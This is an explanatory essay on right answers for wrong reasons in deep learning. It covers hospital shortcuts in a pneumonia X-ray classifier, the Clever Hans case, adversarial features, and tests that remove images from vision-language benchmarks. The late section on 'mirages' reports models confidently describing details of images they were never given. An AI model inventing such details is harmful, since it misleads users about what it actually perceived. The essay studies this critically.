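# Explainability, interpretability and right answers for wrong reasons in deep learning

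## Asking how a model reached an output and why it uses the features it does

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program called a neural network learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. People use such networks to read X-rays, translate text and run chatbots. Explainability and interpretability are the usual names for the attempt to find out what a network does with its input, and the research field is often called explainable AI, or XAI. Much of the interest in it comes from the fact that a network can give right answers for reasons unrelated to the task. For example, a network that correctly reports pneumonia may be relying on the lungs in the X-ray, or on traces that one hospital's equipment leaves on every image. Counting the correct answers will not always show which.

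### Where the numbers in a network come from

A network computes its output through a long series of arithmetic steps. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness values of a picture's pixels. The first layer multiplies these by adjustable numbers, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple fixed function, such as one that turns every negative value into zero. The results go into the next layer, which does the same with its own adjustable numbers. Each layer computes h = f(Wx + b), where x is the incoming list, W and b hold the adjustable numbers (the parameters), and f is the fixed function. The final output might be a single number p between 0 and 1, which people read as the probability of a disease.

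Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network of this sort on chest X-rays. It had 6,963,081 parameters, and nobody set them by hand. The group took its starting values from a network already trained on ordinary photographs, then ran through many thousands of X-rays for which it had a label y: 1 if the film counted as showing pneumonia, 0 if not. For each film the computer works out a penalty,

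L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

which is small when p lies near the label and grows without limit as p approaches the wrong end of the scale. Training then shifts every parameter w a little in the direction that lowers the penalty. In its simplest form the rule is w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, with a step size η that began at 0.01 in this study.

The formula has no term for lungs, so any property of the film that brings p closer to y will lower the penalty, whether or not a radiologist would care about it. Such properties are called features. More generally, a feature is anything about the input or the network's internal activity that the output can depend on.

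Inspecting a trained network's parameters does not by itself show why the network produces a given output. A programmer can usually state the purpose of a line of ordinary code, but a trained parameter is the result of a great many small corrections and affects the output only in combination with millions of others. Namatēvs, Sudars and Dobrājs (2022), in *Interpretability versus Explainability*, likewise write that how these networks reach their decisions can be hard to understand because people train them rather than program them directly.

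Developers hold back some examples to check whether training has worked. Zech and colleagues assigned 70% of the patients to training, 10% to a set for decisions such as when to stop training, and 20% to a test set that played no part in training. A good score on the test set is evidence that the network has done more than memorise its training films. It is much weaker evidence that the network will work on films from elsewhere, because the test films come from the same hospitals and scanners as the training films and were labelled in the same way.

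### Three answers for one chest X-ray classifier

Asking how a trained network reached an output means asking what computation led from the input to that output. Someone who asks why the model uses certain features may want to know what in training caused it to use them (origin) or whether they are good grounds for the answer (justification). Experiments on training can settle the origin. Justification requires a standard from outside the network, such as knowledge of the disease being diagnosed and a decision about what the program is for.

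The pneumonia network shows how different the answers to these two questions can be. Zech and colleagues trained it on pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They scored it by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher output than a randomly chosen one without. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University's hospital network, which were not in its training data.

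The network scored 0.931 on the two hospitals' films combined, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's films alone and 0.733 on the NIH's. Networks trained on only one hospital's films scored about the same on that hospital's films, with 0.802 for Mount Sinai and 0.750 for the NIH. Training on both hospitals therefore did almost nothing to improve the ranking of patients within either one, and the high combined score came from comparisons between patients at different hospitals. Pneumonia was on 34.2% of Mount Sinai's films and 1.2% of the NIH's, so a rule that ranked films only by hospital scored 0.861.

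That number follows from the study's own counts. About 91% of the pneumonia films came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others came from the NIH. In 73% of random pairs of one film with pneumonia and one without, the pneumonia film is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH, so the rule ranks them correctly. In another 25%, both films come from the same hospital and the rule does no better than chance. The rule therefore scores 0.73 plus half of 0.25, or roughly 0.86, without using any medical information.

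A complete account of how the pneumonia network reached an output would list its 6,963,081 parameters and the arithmetic that joins them, but no person could use it. A shorter account would name the features and trace how they lead to the output, but the evidence for this is indirect. The group trained a separate network to identify the hospital a film came from, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH films. Heat maps of this second network divided each film into 49 regions. On average, about 36 of them were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty, and a metal token that technicians place at the corner of the picture was especially influential. These maps show that the films contain traces of the hospital and that a network of this design can detect them, but not that the pneumonia network uses them. The pneumonia network also did not rely on hospital traces alone.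 It scored 0.815 in Indiana, higher than the single-hospital networks did there (0.725 and 0.756), though the comparison is loose because there were few cases.

There is stronger evidence for why the network came to use the hospital as a feature, because Zech and colleagues ran an experiment on it. They assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall, and varied only how the cases were divided between the two. With 5% at each hospital, the network scored 0.739 on new films from the same hospitals and 0.732 on films from Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 at the same hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana contributed only 39 films with pneumonia, so the last figure could be off by nearly 0.1 either way, but the gap is far larger than that. Unequal rates in the training data pushed the network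 towards using the hospital as a feature. The hospitals' original rates were unequal partly because most of Mount Sinai's films came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and partly because the labelling there counted a film as positive even where the radiologist had raised pneumonia only as a possibility.

Measurements on the network can't settle whether using the hospital to predict pneumonia is justified, because that depends on what the prediction is for. A bookmaker might defend the hospital as a good ground, since films from Mount Sinai were more likely to carry the pneumonia label. A doctor at Mount Sinai already knows where she works and wants to know which of her patients has pneumonia, so the hospital's contribution to the score is worthless to her. A feature can also work across hospitals without being a good ground.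 Zech and colleagues give the example of chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A network that detects the tube might work well at other hospitals and still be of little clinical use, because a patient with a tube already has the diagnosis. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites an earlier measurement by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, in which a network for detecting collapsed lungs had an AUC of 0.940 on films with chest tubes and 0.770 on films without. A feature that predicts the right answer in the data at hand but isn't what the task is about is called a shortcut.

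### What people mean by explainability and interpretability

It would be convenient if the field's two favourite words matched these questions. They do not, and one writer's "explainability" is regularly another's "interpretability".

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tries to distinguish transparency, explainability and interpretability in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of its risk management framework, which it is now revising. In its scheme, transparency can answer "what happened" in a system. Explainability answers "how" the system made a decision. Interpretability answers "why" it made the decision and what the decision means to the user.

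Broniatowski (2021) gives the reasoning behind the scheme in an earlier report for the same institute, *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. He starts from experimental psychology, particularly a theory that people store both a precise version and a rough gist of the same information. For him, an explanation describes the mechanism that produced an output and is judged against the implementation. An interpretation gives the output's meaning in context and is judged against the system's purpose. In his example, a car's "check engine" light comes on. The explanation is that the car's internal programming detected irregularities in the fuel flow. The interpretation, for the driver, is that the car needs to go to a mechanic.

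He works through a rejected rental application in the same way. In the explanation, he puts the applicant's data into the model's equation and shows that the result falls below the threshold. The interpretation is that the applicant has no rental history and would do well to build one.

The "why" in this scheme combines different things, though it hardly includes origin. Part of it is justification. Broniatowski says that a classifier that sorts job applicants by age or race fails its purpose, however well anyone can describe its workings. The advice to see a mechanic isn't justification, because it would be the same if a loose wire had lit the lamp. A driver can therefore have a good interpretation in Broniatowski's sense without knowing whether the light came on for a good reason.

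In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) calls a model interpretable when its designers have constrained its form so that people can use it or so that it fits what they know about the subject. A short list of if-then rules would qualify. She adds that the details depend on the domain and that no all-purpose definition is possible. In the usage she describes and dislikes, an explanation is a second model built afterwards to imitate an opaque one. An account that a separate method produces after training is commonly called a post hoc explanation.

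Her objection bears directly on the question of how a model reached an output. Suppose a program predicts rearrest from age and criminal history and never uses race. In her data, both of those correlate with race, so an imitation built on race could match the program's predictions quite well. Anyone using it to explain a prediction to a defendant would then wrongly attribute the prediction to race. The imitation would produce the right outputs from the wrong features, which is the same fault people hope to find in the original model by using it. Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions call for models that need no such imitation.

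*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) questions whether "interpretability" refers to a single property. Lipton found that papers called their models interpretable without defining the term, and he divided what they seemed to mean into transparency ("how does the model work?") and post hoc explanation ("what else can the model tell me?"). A model might count as transparent because a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, because each part has a plain meaning, or because the training procedure comes with guarantees, such as always arriving at the same solution. A model can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. A linear model with thousands of inputs fails the first, and a compact neural network may be easier to follow than a deep decision tree. Even a single weight can mislead. In Lipton's example, the link between vaccination and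 flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has information on age and immune deficiency.

Namatēvs and colleagues, who set out to clear up the confusion, define interpretability as a person's ability "to understand and trust the decision" of a deep learning model, and explainability as the ability to justify the cause of the rule behind its results. They apply both definitions to a model that sorts chest X-rays into normal, COVID-19 and pneumonia. The results are interpretable if the physician can follow how they came about and trusts them. Explainability also requires identifying which patterns, pixels and places in the network were responsible. Both definitions therefore concern how the model reached its output, and they differ largely in detail. Including trust is a weakness because trust is a state of the physician, who might trust the results after seeing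 only the figure of 0.931.

Other authors reverse the NIST assignment. Raj (2025), in *Clarifying Model Transparency*, uses interpretability for "how", meaning an understanding of the whole model, and explainability for "why", meaning the reasons for one prediction. The Royal Society's *Explainable AI* (2019), as the online course XAI Tutorials reproduces its definitions, links interpretability to how the technology works and explainability to "why or how a conclusion was reached", so explainability covers both questions. *Position* (2026), a paper on causality in explainable AI, places "Why (not)?" under interpretability, as NIST does. Zhong (2026), reviewing the literature in *GFGE*, found that some authors treat interpretability as a precondition of explainability, some treat explainability as a precondition of interpretability, and others treat the words as synonyms. *Explainable artificial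 intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, acknowledges a difference in meaning but uses the terms interchangeably.

Practitioners also disagree about what the two words mean. In interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 7 of 15 participants considered them interchangeable, while 10 took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, including its inner workings. With only 15 participants, these figures are just an illustration. Standardisation has not yet helped much. ISO (2025), the international standards body, used both words in the title of a technical specification, but its summary refers only to "explainability objectives".

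Mechanistic interpretability is a research field that tries to work out what a network's internal parts compute. By the NIST definitions its name is wrong, since a mechanism answers "how". Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) applied its methods to chest X-rays in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, objecting that Zech and colleagues could not say which components of a network implement the shortcut. The network they studied divides an image into patches and has 144 attention heads, each of which spreads a weight over the patches. In 123 of 200 films, one head gave much more weight to the top left corner, where hospitals often stamp text, than to the lungs. When they filled in the corner with matching tissue texture, the head's weight on the lungs rose in those 123 films but not in the others.

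This is a good partial answer to a how question because it shows what one component responds to. But when Muhumuza and Kalenzi switched off the corresponding head in a classifier trained for X-ray diagnosis, only 10 of 200 predictions changed, and the text-sensitive films were no more affected than the rest. They infer that other heads carry the same signal, but the result fits just as well with a classifier whose answers never depended on the text. The head's origin is also less obvious than it seems, because they first found it in a network trained on general photographs, before any training on X-rays.

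### Which of the disagreements matter

Raj and NIST want the same things from a model and differ only in the labels they use. The same is true of most of the camps in Zhong's review, so a reader can translate between their terms with little loss.

Rudin's objection to post hoc explanation remains whichever terms are used, because the issue is whether a second model's explanation of the first is acceptable evidence or people must be able to understand the first model itself. Raj calls relying on such explanations "frequently a pragmatic approach" for complex networks, so long as nobody mistakes them for an understanding of the whole network. Rudin would reply that if explanations are right nine times in ten, the person relying on them cannot tell which one is wrong.

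Researchers also disagree over whether an account should first suit its audience or be true of the mechanism. Broniatowski wants interpretable systems to offer no more detail than a decision requires. Yet the US credit rules he cites require a lender who turns someone down to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". An account could make sense to the applicant and name a factor that any banker would respect, but still break that rule because the program scored something else. Where the concern is right answers for wrong reasons, accuracy has to come first, because a plausible account can keep a wrong reason from being noticed.

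A readable model still leaves open why it uses the features it does. Lipton describes a model that estimated the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. Patients with asthma did die less often, because they had received more aggressive treatment. Someone could see how the model used asthma in its estimate, but they would need knowledge of the hospital to learn that the pattern came from the treatment and that it would be dangerous to use it to decide who can wait.

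From here on, therefore, "the how question" means how a model computed its output, and "the why question" means why it uses the features it does, with origin or justification specified each time. "Explainability" and "interpretability" appear only with the name of the author or organization whose definition is being used, or in the name of a research field.

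## When a correct output rests on a wrong reason

In 1904 a horse named Hans drew crowds in Berlin because he seemed to do arithmetic. When someone asked him to add two numbers, he tapped out the sum with his hoof. He also appeared to read, know the calendar and recognise musical notes. His owner, Mr von Osten, had taught him daily for four years and rewarded him with bread and carrots. In September a commission watched Hans and found no trickery. Hans answered correctly even when von Osten was away and other people asked the questions.

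The psychologist Carl Stumpf then spent several weeks testing the horse with two colleagues, including Oskar Pfungst. Until then the questioners had generally known the answers, but Pfungst's *Clever Hans* describes how the group arranged some trials so that nobody present did. To test reading, they showed Hans cards with numbers that only he could see. He tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials, compared with 98% of 42 trials in which the questioner knew the number. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, and 29 of 31 when the men repeated the tests knowing the answers.

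Hans was therefore getting the answers from people. To find out how, Pfungst put large blinders on him and had the questioner stand either in view or out of sight. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner, but in only two (6%) of the 35 in which he certainly could not. In 39 of 108 earlier trials with smaller blinders, nobody could tell whether Hans had peered round the edge, and he was right in 72% of those 39. Von Osten had counted such doubtful trials as trials without sight, which made it look as if Hans needed no visual sign.

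Pfungst eventually noticed that after asking a question, people bent forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they raised their heads with a tiny jerk, and he stopped. They did not know they were making these movements. Pfungst then learned to make them on purpose. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six trials of this kind gave similar results.

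Arithmetic and watching the questioner both lead to the right answer whenever the questioner knows it, so ordinary trials could not distinguish them, however many were run. Bringing in new questioners did not help, because they also knew the answers and moved their heads. Stumpf and Pfungst had to separate the cue from the answer. When the questioner did not know the answer, Hans had no useful cue and failed, which showed that he needed it. When the questioner stayed bent past 7, the cue indicated one number and arithmetic another, and Hans followed the cue. A conflict case is a test input for which a shortcut and the relevant feature indicate different answers.

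Hans wore the same blinders in the trials where he was right 89% of the time, so he didn't fail in the others simply because the blinders upset him.

### Rules that pass the ordinary test

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar problem in a very small network trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the stars and moons appeared in other positions, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to distinguish them by position rather than by shape.

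A network could have solved the original task in at least three ways: by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Testing it on pictures with the original arrangement cannot show which rule it learned. Moving the shapes reveals whether it relies on position, and varying their size reveals whether it counts pixels.

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by the tests they pass. Some rules fail even on the training data. Others overfit, which means they work on the training data but fail on an ordinary test set. A shortcut rule passes the ordinary test but fails when the data change systematically. The intended rule works in both cases. The pneumonia network in the previous section was not overfitting in this sense, because it did well on new patients from the same hospitals.

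In *Model Science*, Biecek and Samek (2025) call a model "right for the wrong reason" when its correct predictions rely on misleading patterns, as with an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag. They call randomly chosen test data "optimistic" and reserve "realistic" for data from another period, region or device.

Geirhos and colleagues also propose that researchers should not credit a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain its results equally well. They adapted this rule from one that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan wrote for the study of animals. It is good advice about what to rule out first, but showing that a particular model uses a shortcut still takes an experiment like Pfungst's.

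### A thousand X-rays

Two models can have the same accuracy for different reasons. Suppose a test set has 1,000 chest X-rays, each with one of two hospital markers. One marker usually appears with the disease and the other without it, so the marker agrees with the diagnosis on 950 X-rays and conflicts with it on the other 50.

Model A's output depends only on the marker, so it gets all 950 agreeing films right and all 50 conflict cases wrong. Model B's output depends only on signs of the disease. It is right 95% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the marker, so it gets about 903 agreeing films and 47 conflict cases right.

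There are also models in between. Suppose model C uses both kinds of evidence and, when they disagree, follows each half the time.

| Model | Right on the 950 agreeing films | Right on the 50 conflict cases | Right on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: marker only | 950 | 0 | 950 |
| B: disease only | about 903 | about 47 | about 950 |
| C: both | about 926 | about 24 | about 950 |

All three models score 95% overall. Model C gains on A in the conflict cases but loses as much on the agreeing films where the marker would have corrected a misreading. We therefore can't tell from overall accuracy how much any of these models relies on the marker, but we can tell a great deal from accuracy on the conflict cases. Fifty films are plenty to distinguish A from B but less useful for measuring partial reliance, since chance alone could easily move model C's 24 up or down by seven.

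The difference matters when a new hospital uses the models. If the marker matches the diagnosis on only half the films there, model A's accuracy drops to 50%, while model B's stays at 95%, provided the disease looks the same as at the original hospitals.

### What makes a reason wrong

In the example, the reason is clearly wrong because the marker is stipulated to be irrelevant. With real features, people have to decide whether a reason is wrong, and they use different standards. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, examined how 287 papers justified calling a correlation spurious. A paper could fall into more than one category. In 44% of them, the objection was that the correlation would not hold on new data; in 36%, that it was irrelevant to the task; in 28%, that it was harmful; and in 18%, that a person would not use the feature.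 Only 4% used a causal definition, although that is the standard meaning of "spurious" in statistics.

The complaint about instability is the most practical of these, but it is incomplete until someone specifies the settings in which the model has to work. Bell and Wang point out that every correlation fails in some conceivable data, so requiring features to work everywhere would rule them all out. A developer has to say whether the model is for one hospital, every hospital in the country, or patients whom the training data barely cover.

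A causal standard, which requires features to cause the answer, looks more principled. On a common view, one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight, which both vary with the phase of the moon. Each helps to predict the other, although changing the tide would not change the light. The correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, yet it is stable and useful. In diagnosis, a causal standard would exclude the best evidence on an X-ray, because the shadow is an effect of pneumonia rather than its cause. A sensible version therefore has to accept effects of the disease too.

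Asking what an expert would use is a good way to find suspicious features, but it is a poor way to establish that a model is wrong to use them. Geirhos and colleagues note that in medicine people may want a model to do better than humans, which could mean using evidence that humans miss. Experts also differ from one another, as do ordinary observers. Bell and Wang cite research in which findings about visual perception changed substantially when psychologists repeated the studies in other societies.

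Some features are wrong to use, even if they predict well, because a law or a moral rule forbids them. Geirhos and colleagues describe a hiring tool that Amazon developed from past hiring decisions. The tool favoured men because gender was a good predictor of those decisions. Removing applicants' names would not have helped, because the tool could infer gender from clues such as the name of a women's college.

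The chest tubes from the previous section show how the standards can conflict. A network that relies on the tube to detect a collapsed lung meets most of them. The link is causal because a collapsed lung leads to the tube. Tubes are a common treatment across hospitals, a radiologist who saw one would draw the same conclusion, and no rule forbids using it. But Zech and colleagues warn that in an emergency department, such a network might clear patients with a collapsed lung because they haven't been treated yet and so have no tube.

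The developer can resolve much of this conflict by stating what the model is for. A chest tube is useless for finding collapsed lungs before treatment, but it may be good evidence for counting past cases in an archive.

In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) define shortcuts relative to a task. They mark some input features as relevant to solving the task in the intended way, and call any correlation between the other features and the answer spurious. A model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation. In their main example, a model sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. If the task is to judge by the bird's characteristics, the lake behind it is a shortcut. If the task is instead to judge the same photographs by habitat, the lake is relevant and the bird's own features are the shortcut.

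Steinmann and colleagues say a correlation can be spurious even if it is perfect, whereas Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as something that has to fail somewhere. The first definition is better for someone checking a model, because it doesn't require waiting for a failure. People often discover a shortcut when it fails elsewhere, but the feature was just as irrelevant before then.

A wrong reason is a shortcut or an invalid step that a correct output depends on. Invalid steps become important with language models that write out their reasoning. For every kind of model, the output must actually depend on the shortcut or step. For example, a marker in the corner of an X-ray is not a wrong reason if the output would be the same without it.

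### Features that mean nothing to people

All this assumes that people can recognise a relevant feature, which Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) give grounds for doubting in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. In a well-known case, a network classified an altered picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Ilyas and colleagues argue that many such errors come from patterns that predict the right label but that people can't perceive, whereas many researchers had regarded the errors as flaws in the network or the effect of noise in its training data.

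Their definition of a useful feature is simple. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let f(x) be the value of a feature for input x, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The feature is useful to degree ρ if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, with ρ > 0,

where E is the average over a particular distribution of data. In other words, the feature tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robust if this average stays positive even after an adversary has made the most damaging small change allowed to each input. A useful feature that fails this second requirement helps on normal images, but an adversary can turn it against the network.

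To show that such features exist, the group took photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, and altered each one very slightly until a trained network assigned it to a different class. They then relabelled each photograph with that class, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained new networks on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested them on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

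With randomly chosen new classes, the networks classified 63.3% of the normal photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and about 10% by guessing. In a second version, the new class depended on the old one; for instance, every dog was labelled "cat". A network that learned from visible shapes would label real dogs as cats and do worse than chance, but the networks still scored 43.7%. This is in effect a conflict test carried out during training, and it is strong evidence that the tiny alterations contained something that helps identify real animals.

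Others have narrowed the claim without overturning it. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that faint traces of robust features in the alterations could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% score in the random version. That explanation works less well for the second version, where the robust features mostly point to the wrong class. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that reflect faults in one classifier rather than patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that both kinds can exist, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls the kind that comes from a particular network's blind spots "adversarial bugs".

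So a feature isn't wrong merely because it means nothing to people, but a predictive feature isn't necessarily a good reason either. The definition of usefulness takes an average, E, over a particular distribution, so a feature's usefulness can change when the distribution does. In the example of the thousand X-rays, suppose that half the patients have the disease and half the films carry each marker. Give the marker a value of +1 or −1. It matches the label on 950 films and contradicts it on 50, so its usefulness is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. Model B's reading of the disease also scores 0.90. At a hospital where the marker matches the label only half the time, its usefulness is 0, and where the markers are reversed, it is negative.

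Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, connects this to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far fits "emeralds are grue" as well as "emeralds are green", so we cannot tell from past observations alone which description will hold in the future. Similarly, a developer cannot tell from a test set from the original hospitals whether a model has learned to detect the marker or the disease.

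Buckner thinks some sciences may need features that people cannot understand, and his main example is protein folding. But he distinguishes real features of the world from artefacts of the method, such as the flare a camera lens adds to a photograph, and notes that artefacts can also be useful for prediction. An unintelligible feature therefore needs more testing where people will use the model, because nobody can use knowledge of the subject to predict when it will fail. Ilyas and colleagues point out that as long as a model relies on such features, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model.

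### Lucky guesses and memorised answers

Right answers can also occur without any shortcut. Hans tended to tap 3, so he would sometimes be right when the answer was 3. Pfungst gave him no credit for those answers. A lucky guess has no reliable connection with the question, and repeating the test with questions that have other answers exposes it. The same is true of a classifier that always gives the most common answer. Pneumonia was rare at the NIH, so a program that always output "no pneumonia" would be right on 98.8% of the films there.

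A lucky guess can be hard to tell from a response to a cue that the tester has overlooked. When Pfungst asked Hans for the weekday of various dates, the horse got 4 of 14 right. Guessing among seven days would give about two, so four could be luck. But the horse's keeper was present and happened to know those four weekdays. When Pfungst moved on to more distant dates, which the keeper couldn't work out either, the right answers stopped.

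A model can give a memorised answer only for an example it was trained on. A lookup table of X-rays and diagnoses, for example, would work only for the X-rays it contains. Testing on new examples therefore usually exposes memorisation, though not shortcuts, which can work on new examples too. Memorisation can still go unnoticed if the test set overlaps with the training data. Zech and colleagues guarded against this with data from Mount Sinai and the NIH by assigning whole patients, rather than individual X-rays, to the training or test set.

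### Writing down the reasons before looking

The first step in checking a model is to write down what it is for, which features would be right reasons for its answers, and which other features might predict those answers. This has to come before anyone looks at how the model behaves, because afterwards it is too easy to justify whatever turns up. For example, someone who learns that a bird classifier relies on the lake in the background can decide that habitat was part of the task.

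For the pneumonia network, a short list might look like this:

| Feature | Verdict for a doctor diagnosing a patient | Films that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the lungs that a radiologist accepts as signs of pneumonia | Right reason | Films with these signs from a hospital where pneumonia is rare |
| Metal token or printed text in the corner | Wrong reason | Films of healthy lungs with the token of a hospital where pneumonia is common |
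| Portable X-ray machine | Wrong reason, though it may predict pneumonia at many hospitals | Portable films of patients without pneumonia |
| Contrast or compression typical of one hospital | Wrong reason | The same film after processing in another hospital's style |

The features a model might wrongly rely on can come from the world or from how people collected the data. In Steinmann and colleagues' examples, waterbirds really do spend more time near water, whereas a photographer's signature might appear only on the waterbird pictures because of how someone assembled the collection. Subject specialists are more likely to think of the first kind of feature, and the people who gathered the data are more likely to know about the second.

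Once Pfungst suspected that questioners' head movements were cueing Hans, he worked out what else had to be true and checked each prediction. If he was right, the movements would accompany von Osten's successes, recur with other successful questioners, and be missing or badly timed when Hans failed. Suppressing them would cause errors, and making them deliberately would control the tapping.

Stating a prediction in advance does not make a test reliable if the person running it can influence the result. Von Osten believed that Hans could hear questions spoken only in the mind, and he predicted that the horse would fail if the sound was blocked. In his own demonstrations, 95% of Hans's answers were wrong in 20 trials with the sound supposedly blocked, and all were right in 28 trials without an effective block. When Pfungst repeated the experiment, Hans answered correctly even with the sound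 blocked. Pfungst attributed von Osten's results to autosuggestion, meaning that von Osten's expectations had shaped the experiment.

The list will also be incomplete. Zech and colleagues had no analysis plan fixed in advance, and they calculated how well the hospital alone would rank the films only after outside reviewers had seen the work. They also found that a network could distinguish Mount Sinai's inpatient films from its emergency films with no errors in 6,254 cases. They noticed only later, when they looked through the images by hand, that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency films were stored with their colours inverted, so that air appeared white. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%), so even a model built for that one hospital could have used the difference between the films. A suspected cue found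 this late also belongs on the list, with a note of when it was found, and the fairest test of it uses films that weren't used to find it.

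## Testing the model with evidence removed, changed or set in conflict

Someone with a list of possible wrong reasons can test many of them just by sending the model inputs and recording its outputs, without looking inside the network. The easiest test is to remove the evidence the answers should depend on, ask the same questions again and count how many answers are still right.

### Questions about images that are not there

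In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) began by asking vision-language models, which take pictures and text together as input, 200 questions about images without attaching any images. The questions covered 20 categories, from chest X-rays to crowd scenes. On average, the models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. The group calls such an answer a mirage. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for example, gave the number of a Texas licence plate and, for another question, reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. Adding an instruction to rely on the visual evidence made mirages more common. Miah (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, found mirage rates between 57.3% and 75.0% in 14 vision-language models.

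A model can produce a mirage and still answer correctly. Asadi and colleagues tested four leading models of 2025 on six benchmarks (standard sets of questions for comparing models), with and without the images. They used the same wording both times and didn't warn the models that anything was missing. Without images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average.

The group calls this ratio the mirage score. If a model gets 56% of the questions right without images and 70% with them, its score is

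56 / 70 = 0.8.

Some of the 56% is luck, though. With four options per question, guessing gets 25% right, so a better measure subtracts 25 points from both figures:

(56 − 25) / (70 − 25) = 31 / 45 ≈ 0.69.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, use the same correction for language tests. The correction matters most for yes/no questions, which make up one of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD. If a model scored 70% on such questions with the images and 50% by guessing at random without them, its mirage score would be 50/70, or 0.71, before the correction and 0 after it.

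Both versions compare totals, which can hide changes in individual answers. In the example, the model gets 44% of the questions wrong without images. Adding the images could have corrected anywhere from 14% of the questions, with no other changes, to all 44%, with another 30% going from right to wrong. To find the actual figure, a tester has to compare the answers question by question.

*Mirage* reports an experiment on ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model, which cannot process images, on 100,000 of the benchmark's public questions and answers. On held-out questions, it beat every leading vision-language model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. The original language model came out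 about nine months before the benchmark, so it had probably not memorised the answers before fine-tuning.

The comparison was uneven, because the small model had trained on questions from the same source and the radiologists presumably had not. But a model can get a top score on the benchmark without seeing any X-rays, so a top score isn't evidence that a model can read them.

The wording of a removal test can change its result. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, GPT-5.1 did better without the warning in 23, better with it in five and equally well in two. They infer that the model has two ways of working, and that it picks up hidden patterns in the questions only when it answers as if the image were there. That is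 possible, but the instruction to guess also asked for a written reason, so the two conditions differed in more than the warning. Either way, a tester who announces that the image is missing may underestimate how much a model can get from the text.

### Discarding the questions that need no image

Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy called B-Clean. The tester runs every model without images, discards each question that any model got right, and then compares the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. On three benchmarks, this removed about three quarters of the questions. The models' ranking changed on MMMU-Pro and on MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark.

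| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 before and after | Gemini 2.5 Pro before and after | Gemini 3 Pro before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0%, 67.1% | 68.0%, 68.2% | 81.0%, 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5%, 41.1% | 65.9%, 39.1% | 77.8%, 52.3% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5%, 15.4% | 63.5%, 22.1% | 68.8%, 23.2% |

The number of questions B-Clean discards overstates the benchmarks' flaws. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on 1 − (3/4)³, or 58%, of the questions. B-Clean would discard all of these even if the text contained no clue to the answers.

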